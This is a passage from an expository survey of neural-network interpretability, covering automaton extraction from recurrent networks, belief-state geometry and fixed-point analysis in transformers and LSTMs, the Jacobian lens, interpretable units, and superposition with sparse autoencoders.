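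The instability argument is more serious, but it applies only to networks that pull nearby states apart. In the parity unit with weight 8, once two nearby values are close to 0.02 or 0.98, the gap between them shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step. Hidden states that share a cell there will stay together whatever the input, and the extracted automaton is exact. Extraction therefore depends on the network's dynamics, which somebody has to check. Kolen also acknowledged that none of this matters to an engineer who wants the automaton and will throw the network away.

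Jordan Pollack, with whom Kolen worked, had already found trained networks from which automata were hard to extract. In *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, Pollack (1991) trained second-order networks on seven small sets of bit strings. Masaru Tomita had chosen the sets to fit seven simple languages, each recognizable by a finite automaton. Pollack expected the hidden states to form one cluster per automaton state, and in some networks he found compact clumps. In others, the number of distinct states kept growing as he divided the state space into smaller cells. For the seventh set, he estimated that the hidden states had a dimension of 1.4, which means that halving the width of the cells multiplies the number of occupied cells by about 2^1.4, or 2.6. A finite set of points has dimension 0 and a smooth curve has dimension 1. A non-integer dimension is a sign of a fractal, a set with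 similar structure at every scale.

None of the seven networks had learned the smallest automaton for its language. For instance, the network trained to accept only strings of 1s also accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. A network with a fractal set of hidden states may still be equivalent to a finite automaton, because its output may not depend on the fine differences between those states. Pollack hypothesized that whether it is equivalent depends on where the boundary between accepting and rejecting states cuts through the set.

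He illustrated this with a network-like device for balanced parentheses. Its state starts at 1, an opening parenthesis halves it, a closing one doubles it, and the device accepts if the final state is above 0.75. A closing parenthesis with no partner sends the state to 0, where it stays. Each depth of nesting has its own value, such as 1/8 for three unclosed parentheses. A grid of ten equal intervals puts all depths from four upwards into the lowest cell, together with the 0 that marks an error. The extracted automaton would therefore fail on deeply nested strings, and a finer grid would only make the failure start at a greater depth. Later researchers found trained networks that count in a similar way.

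### Asking the network instead of dividing its states

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided a fixed grid and used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. Kolen had cited L* as a reason not to bother with networks for learning such languages. L* builds an automaton from answers about whether particular strings belong to the language. For parity, the empty string is not in the language and "1" is, so they need different states. The string "11" behaves like the empty string for every continuation tested, so these two can share a state. L* thus applies Kolen's definition of a state to a finite number of continuations.

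Running the trained network answers these questions. L* also needs a check that its proposed automaton is right, and nobody can test infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues compared the proposal with a second automaton, defined by a coarse division of the hidden-state space. When the two automata disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, they returned the string to L* as a counterexample, and if the division was too coarse, they refined it at that point only. The method worked even on networks with large hidden states, for which a uniform grid has far too many cells.

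The search for counterexamples also exposed errors in networks that had passed their tests. An LSTM trained to recognize simplified email addresses classified every string in its training and test sets correctly, yet extraction found short strings that it misclassified. Random test strings rarely reveal such errors, whereas this search targets strings on which two descriptions of the network conflict. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the automaton matches the network on untried strings, and for a network that behaves like Pollack's parenthesis device, any finite automaton is only an approximation.

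### Automata without recurrence

A transformer has no single vector that it updates from one symbol to the next, so it isn't obvious where to apply the grid method. The transformer also may not need to follow an automaton step by step. For example, it can compute parity without tracking whether the count of 1s is odd after each symbol. An attention head can average over all positions to get the proportion of 1s, and a feedforward network can use that proportion and the sequence length to determine whether the total is odd.

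Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied such solutions in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. One general method treats each symbol as a function on states and combines neighboring functions in pairs. In parity, a 0 means "keep" and a 1 means "switch". After one round, the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes switch, keep, switch, keep. The second round gives switch, switch, and the third gives keep, so the number of 1s is even. A string of a thousand symbols takes ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, and that a fixed number is enough for many automata. The transformers they trained learned shortcuts, but these often failed on strings unlike those in training.

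Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied trained language models that had to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. Some combined the rearrangements in a tree, much like the pairwise method. Others began with a parity heuristic. Every swap of two objects turns an "even" order into an "odd" one or the reverse, so tracking parity rules out half of the possible orders. These models then used the tree method to choose among the rest. The evidence came from probes, which could recover the parity from early layers in models of the second kind, and from replacing activations with those from another input, which showed how far back each layer's information reached. The mechanisms differed markedly in robustness, and an intermediate training task could steer a model towards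 either.

An automaton extracted from such a model might predict the model's answers perfectly and still misdescribe how it computes them. The automaton always has a current state, but most of the model's layers would instead hold the combined effects of stretches of text.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

In Reber's grammar the string so far always determines the current node. In many random processes it does not, and the best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether transformers represent these probabilities. They generated text from hidden Markov models, which are automata that choose their transitions at random and emit a token at each one. If η is a row vector with the probability of each hidden state, then after token x Bayes' rule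 gives the new belief

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) 1)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The denominator, in which 1 is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their example processes emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle endlessly. An observer with no information gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. Before seeing it, the observer gave a probability of 1/3 to the fixed 1 and 1/6 to a random bit that came out as 1. The observer therefore now believes that a random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is another 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so the observer knows the stage for certain.

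With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs after all possible strings form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3's output and recorded the 64 numbers of the final residual stream for every possible input. Linear regression from these numbers to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal. The fit held up when they used only 20 per cent of the data for the regression and tested it on the rest, and it improved as the transformer trained. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the regression's predictions collapsed to a point, which shows that regression does not produce this fractal from arbitrary activations.

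In Mess3, different beliefs also lead to different predictions for the next token, so the transformer might have represented only those predictions. A second process, RRXOR, makes it possible to tell the difference. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, like the two grammar nodes that the three-unit networks failed to distinguish. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. But Shai and colleagues found this geometry only after joining the activations of all layers into one long vector, because no single layer contained it.

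They did not test how the transformer computes its beliefs. Bayes' rule works one token at a time, while attention processes all tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, analysed a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 and found that it computes beliefs in two steps. First, the attention head adds one of three vectors for each earlier token. These vectors point towards the corners of a triangle, and their weights shrink by a constant factor per step back. For one setting of the process, the researchers' theory predicted a factor of 0.55, and the trained weights matched it closely. Each token's correction to the belief is therefore independent of the other tokens. The sums form a different fractal from the one that Bayes' rule gives, and the feedforward network then bends it into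 the correct shape.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this approach to transformers that model interacting agents. It also notes that the idea of defining a state by what it predicts has a separate history in reinforcement learning, going back to the 1960s.

### Two kinds of fractal

The fractals of Pollack and of Shai and colleagues arise from the same mathematics. Each symbol has its own map from points to points, and the fractal is the set of all points that some sequence of these maps can reach. Every point in the set is the image of another under one of the maps, so the set consists of smaller, distorted copies of itself, one for each symbol. Pollack recognized his networks as a version of the iterated function systems that Michael Barnsley had used to draw fractal ferns. Shai and colleagues similarly attribute their fractal to a Bayesian map applied repeatedly to its own output.

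The sums that Piotrowski and colleagues found in the attention head fit this description too. Adding up token vectors with weights of 1, 0.55, 0.55² and so on gives the same result as repeating

new point = 0.55 × old point + vector for the current token

apart from a rescaling that makes the attention weights add up to 1. This is one of Barnsley's systems. With a factor of 0.5 and three corners, it draws the well-known Sierpinski triangle. The transformer computes in parallel what a very simple recurrent network would compute step by step.

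However, Shai and colleagues' fractal is much stronger evidence than Pollack's that training produced the structure. Pollack's maps were the network's own updates, and the languages he used did not require a fractal. Even an untrained recurrent network has a different map for each symbol, so a fractal set of hidden states may reflect the architecture more than anything the network has learned. Shai and colleagues derived their maps from the process that generated the data, before looking at the transformer, and then matched the points one by one.

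The documented connection between Pollack and Shai and colleagues is a common source, the physicist James Crutchfield's work on the computational structure of chaotic systems. Pollack cited this work and thanked Crutchfield for discussions. Kolen also cited it, as did Omlin and Giles. Shai and colleagues base their theory on computational mechanics, the field that grew out of it. They cite none of the earlier papers on recurrent networks, and their paper gives no sign that they took the method from Pollack.

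Belief states also answer part of Kolen's objection, because they need no grid and, like his definition of a state, depend on the whole future. But to use them, the researcher must know the process that generated the data. Shai and colleagues experimented with processes that had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Nobody can write down the process for natural language, and Shai and colleagues expect its belief states to need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a language model could represent them only in compressed form.

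## Fixed points and attractors

Pollack and Kolen both treated a recurrent network as a dynamical system, which is a state plus a rule that repeatedly updates it. We can ask which states the rule leaves unchanged, where other states end up, and whether a small disturbance grows or dies away. The answers describe the network's memory without dividing its hidden states into cells.

One unit with no input is enough to show how this works:

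h′ = tanh(2h)

A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged, so it satisfies h = tanh(2h). The three solutions are 0, 0.957 and −0.957. Each step multiplies a small distance from a fixed point by roughly the slope of the update there, 2(1 − tanh²(2h)). At 0 the slope is 2, so a state 0.01 away is about 0.02 away after one step and 0.04 after two. At the other two points the slope is 0.17, so the distance shrinks to about a sixth at each step. The point at 0 is therefore unstable, while the other two are attractors. Every positive state moves toward 0.957 and every negative state toward −0.957, so the unit can store one bit.

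An input x can change this memory if the update is tanh(2h + x). If the unit is at −0.957, a single pulse of 2.5 moves it to 0.53, and with no further input it continues to 0.78, 0.92 and on towards 0.957. A pulse of 1 raises it only to −0.72, and it then falls back towards −0.957. The unstable point at 0 separates the values that move towards 0.957 from those that move towards −0.957.

The parity unit from the discussion of automata is the same system on a different scale. If its values are rescaled from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, its update after an input of 0 is exactly tanh(2h). Lowering its weight from 8 to 3 changes this update to tanh(0.75h). The only fixed point is then 0, where the slope is 0.75, which is why that version of the unit drifted to the middle of its range.

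In a network with many units, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces the slope. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's new value per small change in unit j's old value. The Jacobian multiplies a displacement along one of its eigenvectors by the corresponding eigenvalue λ, so k steps near a fixed point multiply the displacement by λ^k. The displacement shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. A negative λ also makes the state jump from one side of the fixed point to the other at each step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it spiral. The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of steps in which a shrinking displacement falls to 37 per cent of its initial size. It is about half a step for λ = 0.17 and 1,000 steps for λ = 0.999.

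### Counting by winding and unwinding

Pollack designed his device for balanced parentheses by hand. *Learning to count without a counter* (Wiles and Elman, 1995) looked at what training would produce for a similar task. Each string had some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, a language no finite automaton can recognize. A network trained to predict the next symbol can't predict when the b's will start, but after the first b it can predict the rest of the string and the start of the next one.

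Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks, each with two hidden units, on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n from 1 to 11. Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose value rose with every a. During the a's, the first unit alternated between the two sides of a fixed point, moving closer to it each time, while the second was switched off. The first b switched the first unit off and the second on. The second unit then alternated around its own fixed point, moving further away each time, until the output signaled the end of the string. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. In *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) used dynamical systems theory to describe such solutions as counters in the space of hidden states.

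The eigenvalues at the two fixed points explain how the network counts. Suppose each a multiplies the displacement from one fixed point by −0.5, and each b multiplies the displacement from the other by −2. Three a's then reduce a distance of 1 to 1/8. If the switch to the second unit preserves that distance, three b's bring it back to 1, and an output threshold at 0.7 detects the last b. The contraction and the expansion have to match closely. If each b expands the distance by a factor of only 1.9, the distance after n a's and n b's is 0.95^n, which is below 0.7 from n = 7 onwards, so the network misses the end of the string.

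This sensitivity fits the training results. After two million training steps, four of the 20 networks handled strings up to n = 12, and one of them reached 18 (the paper's discussion gives 21). After three million steps, none got beyond 11, and many had gone back to predicting whatever symbol they had just read. Wiles and Elman slightly adjusted the best network's recurrent weights by hand, which extended its range to n = 85. The architecture could therefore count much further than it had learned to, but continued training did not keep the weights at the values that had worked best.

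The expansion during the b's also pulls nearby states apart, so Kolen's objection to extracting automata applies here. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* later extended the analysis to networks that also copy and store their counts.

### Searching for fixed points

Wiles and Elman could plot both of their units. For networks with hundreds of units, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the analysis into a general procedure:

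1. Run the trained network on its task and save a sample of its hidden states.
2. Hold the input constant, often at zero. Starting from each saved state, adjust h, leaving the weights alone, to minimize q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|², where F is one update of the network.
3. Keep the points where q reaches zero, which are fixed points, and those where it stops at a very small value, which are "slow points".
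4. Compute the Jacobian at each of these points and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

Sussillo and Barak defined q as half the squared speed of the state, for networks that change continuously in time. The formula in step 2 is the equivalent for networks that update in discrete steps.

Running a network until it settles finds its attractors but not its saddles, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. The one-unit example has the same problem, because the running unit moves away from 0 no matter how close it starts. But q is zero there, and minimizing q from any starting value between −0.44 and 0.44 leads to that point. Slow points matter because a network's memory only has to last as long as the task. A state that drifts slightly over a thousand steps is effectively fixed over a text of a hundred words.

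To test the procedure, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Each of three inputs sent occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. Sussillo and Barak then varied the size of a pulse that would normally flip one bit. Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until the pulse was large enough to move the state to the other memory. Although nobody had designed the network to have this saddle, it separates the two memories just as 0 does in the one-unit memory.

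### Sentiment as a position on a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, including Sussillo, applied the method to text in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative, using 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points for each kind of network.

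These points lay along a curve, with positive reviews towards one end and negative reviews towards the other. A word such as "amazing" pushed the state towards the positive end and "horrible" pushed it towards the negative end, while neutral words had little effect. The network therefore kept a running total of the evidence. Such a curve of fixed points is called a line attractor. The state returns to the curve if pushed off it, but stays wherever it is along the curve.

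The eigenvalues support this account. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had about 100, and the rest were faster. An average review had about 175 words. Over that distance a displacement keeps 84 per cent of its size with a time constant of 1,000, and 17 per cent with one of 100. Near a fixed point, a word with input vector x that comes k steps before the end changes the final state by approximately

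sum over all directions a of λ_a^k × r_a × (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

The matrix J_inp converts the word into an immediate change in the hidden state. Projecting that change onto the left eigenvector ℓ_a gives the amount that the network stores along the corresponding right eigenvector r_a. For the slowest direction, this amount was strongly positive or negative for sentiment words and near zero for neutral ones, and r_a pointed along the line of fixed points.

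Elman's plots showed where hidden states had been. A Jacobian is better evidence about mechanism because it comes from the network's update rule and predicts what the network will do after a small change. But this prediction is a linear approximation. One step of it differed from the LSTM's actual next state by about 10 per cent, and over a whole review these errors built up until the approximation classified much worse than the LSTM.

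The line also leaves out word order. A simple classifier that ignores order got 93.4 per cent of Yelp reviews right, compared with 95.1 per cent for the LSTM, and on IMDB it beat all four kinds of recurrent network. Adding up evidence word by word can therefore explain most of the networks' accuracy, but not how they handle "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) studied this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. The trained network still had a line attractor, but the modifiers pushed its state in additional directions. Their effects decayed after one step for "extremely" and more slowly for "not".

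### From a line to a triangle

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that a network sorting text into more than two classes keeps one fewer running total than there are classes. Networks that sorted news articles into three topics had a flat, roughly triangular sheet of fixed points, with a corner for each topic. The word "football" moved the state towards the sports corner. Four topics gave a tetrahedron, and with artificial data the pattern continued up to ten classes. For N classes, N − 1 totals are enough because the output depends only on the differences between class scores, and N scores have N − 1 independent differences.

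The number of classes does not by itself determine the number of dimensions. Networks that predicted one to five stars for a review used a plane, although the rule would give four dimensions. The plane's two directions corresponded roughly to sentiment and intensity, so "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". When a text could have either, both or neither of two emotion labels, the network needed two independent totals, and the fixed points formed a square. Aitken and colleagues could predict these dimensions from a table of how often each word occurred in each class. As with the circles of months and weekdays, the geometry largely followed the statistics of the data. A strong penalty on large weights during training also reduced the number of dimensions.

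Researchers still use this analysis on recurrent text classifiers, for instance in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026). Aitken and colleagues noted that adding up evidence isn't enough to predict the next word or translate a sentence, though a network might use such totals as part of the process.

### Layers as time steps

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so layer 6 may greatly change a vector that layer 5 leaves unchanged. Fixed points keep their original meaning only in special designs such as looped transformers, which reuse the same layers. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two paths in an ordinary transformer. The "vertical" path follows one token through the layers. The "horizontal" path follows the newest token at one layer while the model generates text. The weights stay the same from step to step along the horizontal path, but the newest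 token's vector is only part of the model's state.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied how activations change from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the activation at a chosen layer with points from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, then followed the result through the remaining layers. In the lower layers, the disturbed paths tended to correct themselves, which they called "attractor-like". They borrowed this method, citing Maheswaranathan and colleagues and similar work in neuroscience. But paths that converge in a two-dimensional projection don't establish an attractor. Activations in this model grow through the layers, so the output of later layers could outweigh an early disturbance without anything pulling the state back.

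*The Geometry of Thought* (2026), which cites Sussillo and Barak as well as Maheswaranathan and colleagues, reports that activations oscillate during reasoning rather than flowing smoothly towards attractors. The oscillation was about equally strong in every subject and at every model size, which suggests it comes from the architecture rather than the task.

Linearization transfers more easily, since every layer has a Jacobian whether or not it has a fixed point. The eigenvalues lose much of their meaning, though. In a recurrent network they predict the effect of many steps because the same matrix, or nearly the same one, acts each time. With different matrices they can mislead completely. Take

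A = [0 2; 0 0] and B = [0 0; 2 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows. All the eigenvalues of A and of B are 0, and applying either matrix twice erases any displacement. Applying B and then A multiplies a displacement in the first coordinate by 4.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, found this effect on a large scale. They computed the Jacobian of every layer in three language models and multiplied each model's Jacobians together to see how a small change in the first layer's input affects the last layer's output. They summarized each product by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the amplification. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of a possible 4,096. When they altered the matrices without changing their eigenvalues, the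 effective rank of the full product rose from about 7 to 45, so the eigenvalues of the separate layers do not account for the narrowing.

They also analyzed an untrained copy of OLMo 3 7B, the kind of baseline that Elman's clustering lacked. Its effective rank across all layers was about 326, compared with 42 after training, so training produces most of the narrowing. Their finding that about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues were complex, which they interpret as rotation, is less informative, because about 99 per cent would be complex in a random matrix of this size.

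Fernando and Guitchounts passed each activation through a layer on its own, so the attention heads had no other positions to attend to. This is a serious gap in the calculation, because the result of 6.7 excludes every effect of one word on another. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much information a language model carries through a whole text.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) instead fits a linear map to the changes in activations between layers recorded for each topic. A fitted map summarizes how activations actually change on a set of texts, whereas a Jacobian gives the effect of a small hypothetical change.

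### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens does include effects between positions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find out which words an activation inclines a model to say, either immediately or later. For each layer they compute

J_layer = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t

The derivative measures how a small change at position t affects the last layer's vector at position t′, where t′ is t or a later position. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J_layer, rescales the result, and applies the model's own output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

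When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens as the model counted, though neither was in the prompt or the answer. The lens also gives each token a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can swap the amounts of two words in an activation and see whether the model's behavior changes.

The older logit lens applies the output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, which assumes that all layers represent information in the same way. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Barez and colleagues point out that both mainly show what the model is about to predict, and that the tuned lens in particular can skip over intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens reads concepts one token at a time, so words that the model splits into several tokens are hard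 to identify. In Sonnet 4.5, this lens is informative only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues present their lens as a refinement of the logit lens, so its documented ancestry lies in transformer research. It shares the chain rule with the sentiment studies. In a linearized recurrent network, the effect of a word on the output scores is

W × (J_rec)^k × J_inp x

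where J_rec is the Jacobian of the recurrent update and W is the output matrix. The lens likewise combines an output matrix with the derivatives of all the computation in between. But J_rec is raised to a power, and that is why its eigenvalues measure how long the network remembers. The lens contains no repeated matrix and offers no such measure.

The two methods also linearize in different places. Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearized near fixed points and could check each approximation against the LSTM's real next state. The lens uses a Jacobian averaged over many prompts, none of them at a fixed point, and applies it to a whole activation, although a Jacobian strictly describes only small changes. Its readings are therefore average tendencies and may be wrong for a particular prompt.

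How well the Jacobian lens works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens on two small models from 2019. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. At the remaining layer it did better by a single rank, 220 against 221.

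## From single units to sparse features

Principal components and line attractors are directions that combine many units, and Elman saw no reason to expect a single unit to mean anything by itself. But watching one unit at a time is simpler, and in the 2010s several groups found LSTM units whose values tracked something recognizable in the text.

### Cells for quotes, brackets and line length

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the Linux kernel source code (6.2 million). Their LSTMs had up to 512 cells per layer. To interpret a cell, they colored each character of a passage by tanh(c), where c is the cell's value, and looked for a pattern.

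One cell's value started high at the beginning of each line and fell a little with every character until the next line break, so it tracked how long the line was so far. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Another grew more active as code became more deeply indented.

The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalize. This is plausible because the same weights compute the LSTM's gates at every step, so a forget gate that stays near 1 for 80 characters of quoted text will probably stay there for 230. But it has to be very near 1, since even a gate at 0.99 loses most of a cell's content over that distance.

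Karpathy and colleagues also counted how often each gate was nearly open (above 0.9) or nearly closed (below 0.1). Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and they described the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell ignored its past entirely. They could not explain why most gates in the first layer stayed between the two thresholds. The upper threshold is too loose to establish long memory, because a gate at 0.91 also counts as nearly open.

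The paper presents cells that looked interpretable, which Karpathy put at about 5 per cent of cells in a blog post the same year. Karpathy and colleagues also did not change any cell's value to see whether the predictions changed. They did show that the networks as a whole use distant text. On *War and Peace*, their best network had a loss of 1.077 per character, against 1.195 for a model that used only the previous 20 characters, and the LSTM did better on special characters that depend on long-range context. But other cells could be responsible for that advantage, while the quote cell's activity is merely correlated with theirs.

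### Units for sentiment and grammatical number

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's states on a smaller set of labeled reviews, with a penalty that favored using few units. One unit received most of the weight. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at a positive value while the network generated text, it wrote positive reviews, and a negative value produced negative ones.

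A simple classifier based on short word sequences reached 91.9 per cent on the same reviews, so the unit's accuracy is less remarkable than it seems. The unit may do little more than add up the sentiment of words and phrases, like the line attractors that Maheswaranathan and colleagues later found in networks trained on sentiment labels. The generated reviews are better evidence because they show that the unit influences what the network writes, but they don't show how much the network depends on the unit when its value isn't fixed by the experimenter.

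Lakretz and colleagues tested that kind of dependence for grammatical number in *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models* (2019). Their network had two layers of 650 units and was trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. After "The boy near the cars", the network should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet". They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the network still preferred the right form.

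Only two units had a large effect when ablated. Ablating one lowered accuracy for singular subjects, and ablating the other lowered it for plural subjects, each by more than ten percentage points on sentences with a misleading noun before the verb. The gates of these units preserved the subject's number. After the subject, the forget gate stayed near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb arrived, so "cars" could not overwrite the number of "boy". Each unit's outgoing weights also favored verb forms that matched the number it stored. Many other units carried number too, but usually that of the most recent noun, which is enough when the verb comes right after its subject.

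Lakretz and colleagues therefore had evidence about these units' inputs and outputs and the effect of removing them. Their search could still miss a function that several units share, because the others can compensate when only one is removed.

A unit that is easy to interpret may be unimportant. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), DeepMind researchers deleted image-classifier neurons that responded to a single class, such as cats, and performance hardly changed. It is safer to find the units that matter first and interpret them afterwards, as Lakretz and colleagues did, than to start with units that look meaningful.

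### Why most units were hard to read

Karpathy estimated that about 95 per cent of the cells had no readable role. Researchers studying image models and transformers met a similar difficulty with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

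Elman's expectation offers one explanation. Suppose a network has two units and represents one feature as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, even though the features are perpendicular. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1986 paper by Paul Smolensky with the general point that concepts need not line up with neurons. The citation documents a link between current work on transformers and the neural-network theory of the 1980s.

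Whether units are likely to line up with features depends on the architecture. In recurrent networks, functions such as tanh and the LSTM's gates act on each coordinate separately, which gives those coordinates a special role. The feedforward neurons of a transformer also have such a function. The residual stream mostly does not. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to get practically the same model. However, Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that individual coordinates of the stream do have some special significance. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the updates to each coordinate separately.

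Rotation does not help if a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Take three features, A, B and C, and two units. Three directions can be spaced 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and treat negative results as zero.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
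|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is present alone is recovered exactly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. If each feature is independently present 1 per cent of the time, this interference affects only about 1 per cent of the cases in which any feature is present. If each is present half the time, the interference affects 57 per cent of those cases. Packing in extra features therefore helps only when they are rare, as many features of language are.

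This arrangement is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the most important features when features were common, but stored more when they were rare, for instance five in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon.

Unit 2 in the table is polysemantic, because it is high for B and low for C. But the earlier pair of units was polysemantic without any superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. They need different remedies. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can't find the three directions in the table, because the variance is the same in every direction when the features are equally common and independent.

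The output matrices of language models provide direct evidence of superposition. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on four families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The vectors for different tokens overlapped, and the overlap was inversely proportional to the model's width, as their theory predicted. Some overlap is unavoidable because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the residual stream has a few thousand dimensions. We can't infer from this result whether individual feedforward neurons mix unrelated concepts.

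### The sparse autoencoder

One early response was to change the transformer's activation function. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* reports that the share of feedforward neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35 to 60 per cent. The change may also have made the remaining features harder to find.

Most researchers instead left the model alone and trained a second network on its activations. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x and computes

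f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f has far more entries than x, each giving the strength of one feature. The columns of W_d, which have length 1, are the features' directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training the autoencoder minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes total feature strength, which encourages the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from only a few features. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

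In the three-feature example, two dictionaries can reconstruct every activation exactly. The first contains the directions A, B and C, and the second contains the positive and negative directions of the two units. Feature A has a total strength of 1 in both. Features B and C each have a total strength of 1 in the first dictionary but 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 in the second. The penalty is therefore lower for the first dictionary, which contains the real features.

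Barez and colleagues trace the sparse autoencoder to decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, beginning with Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 work on how the visual system might represent natural images. The method's documented origins are therefore in vision research, and the earlier studies of recurrent units at most helped define the problem it was meant to solve.

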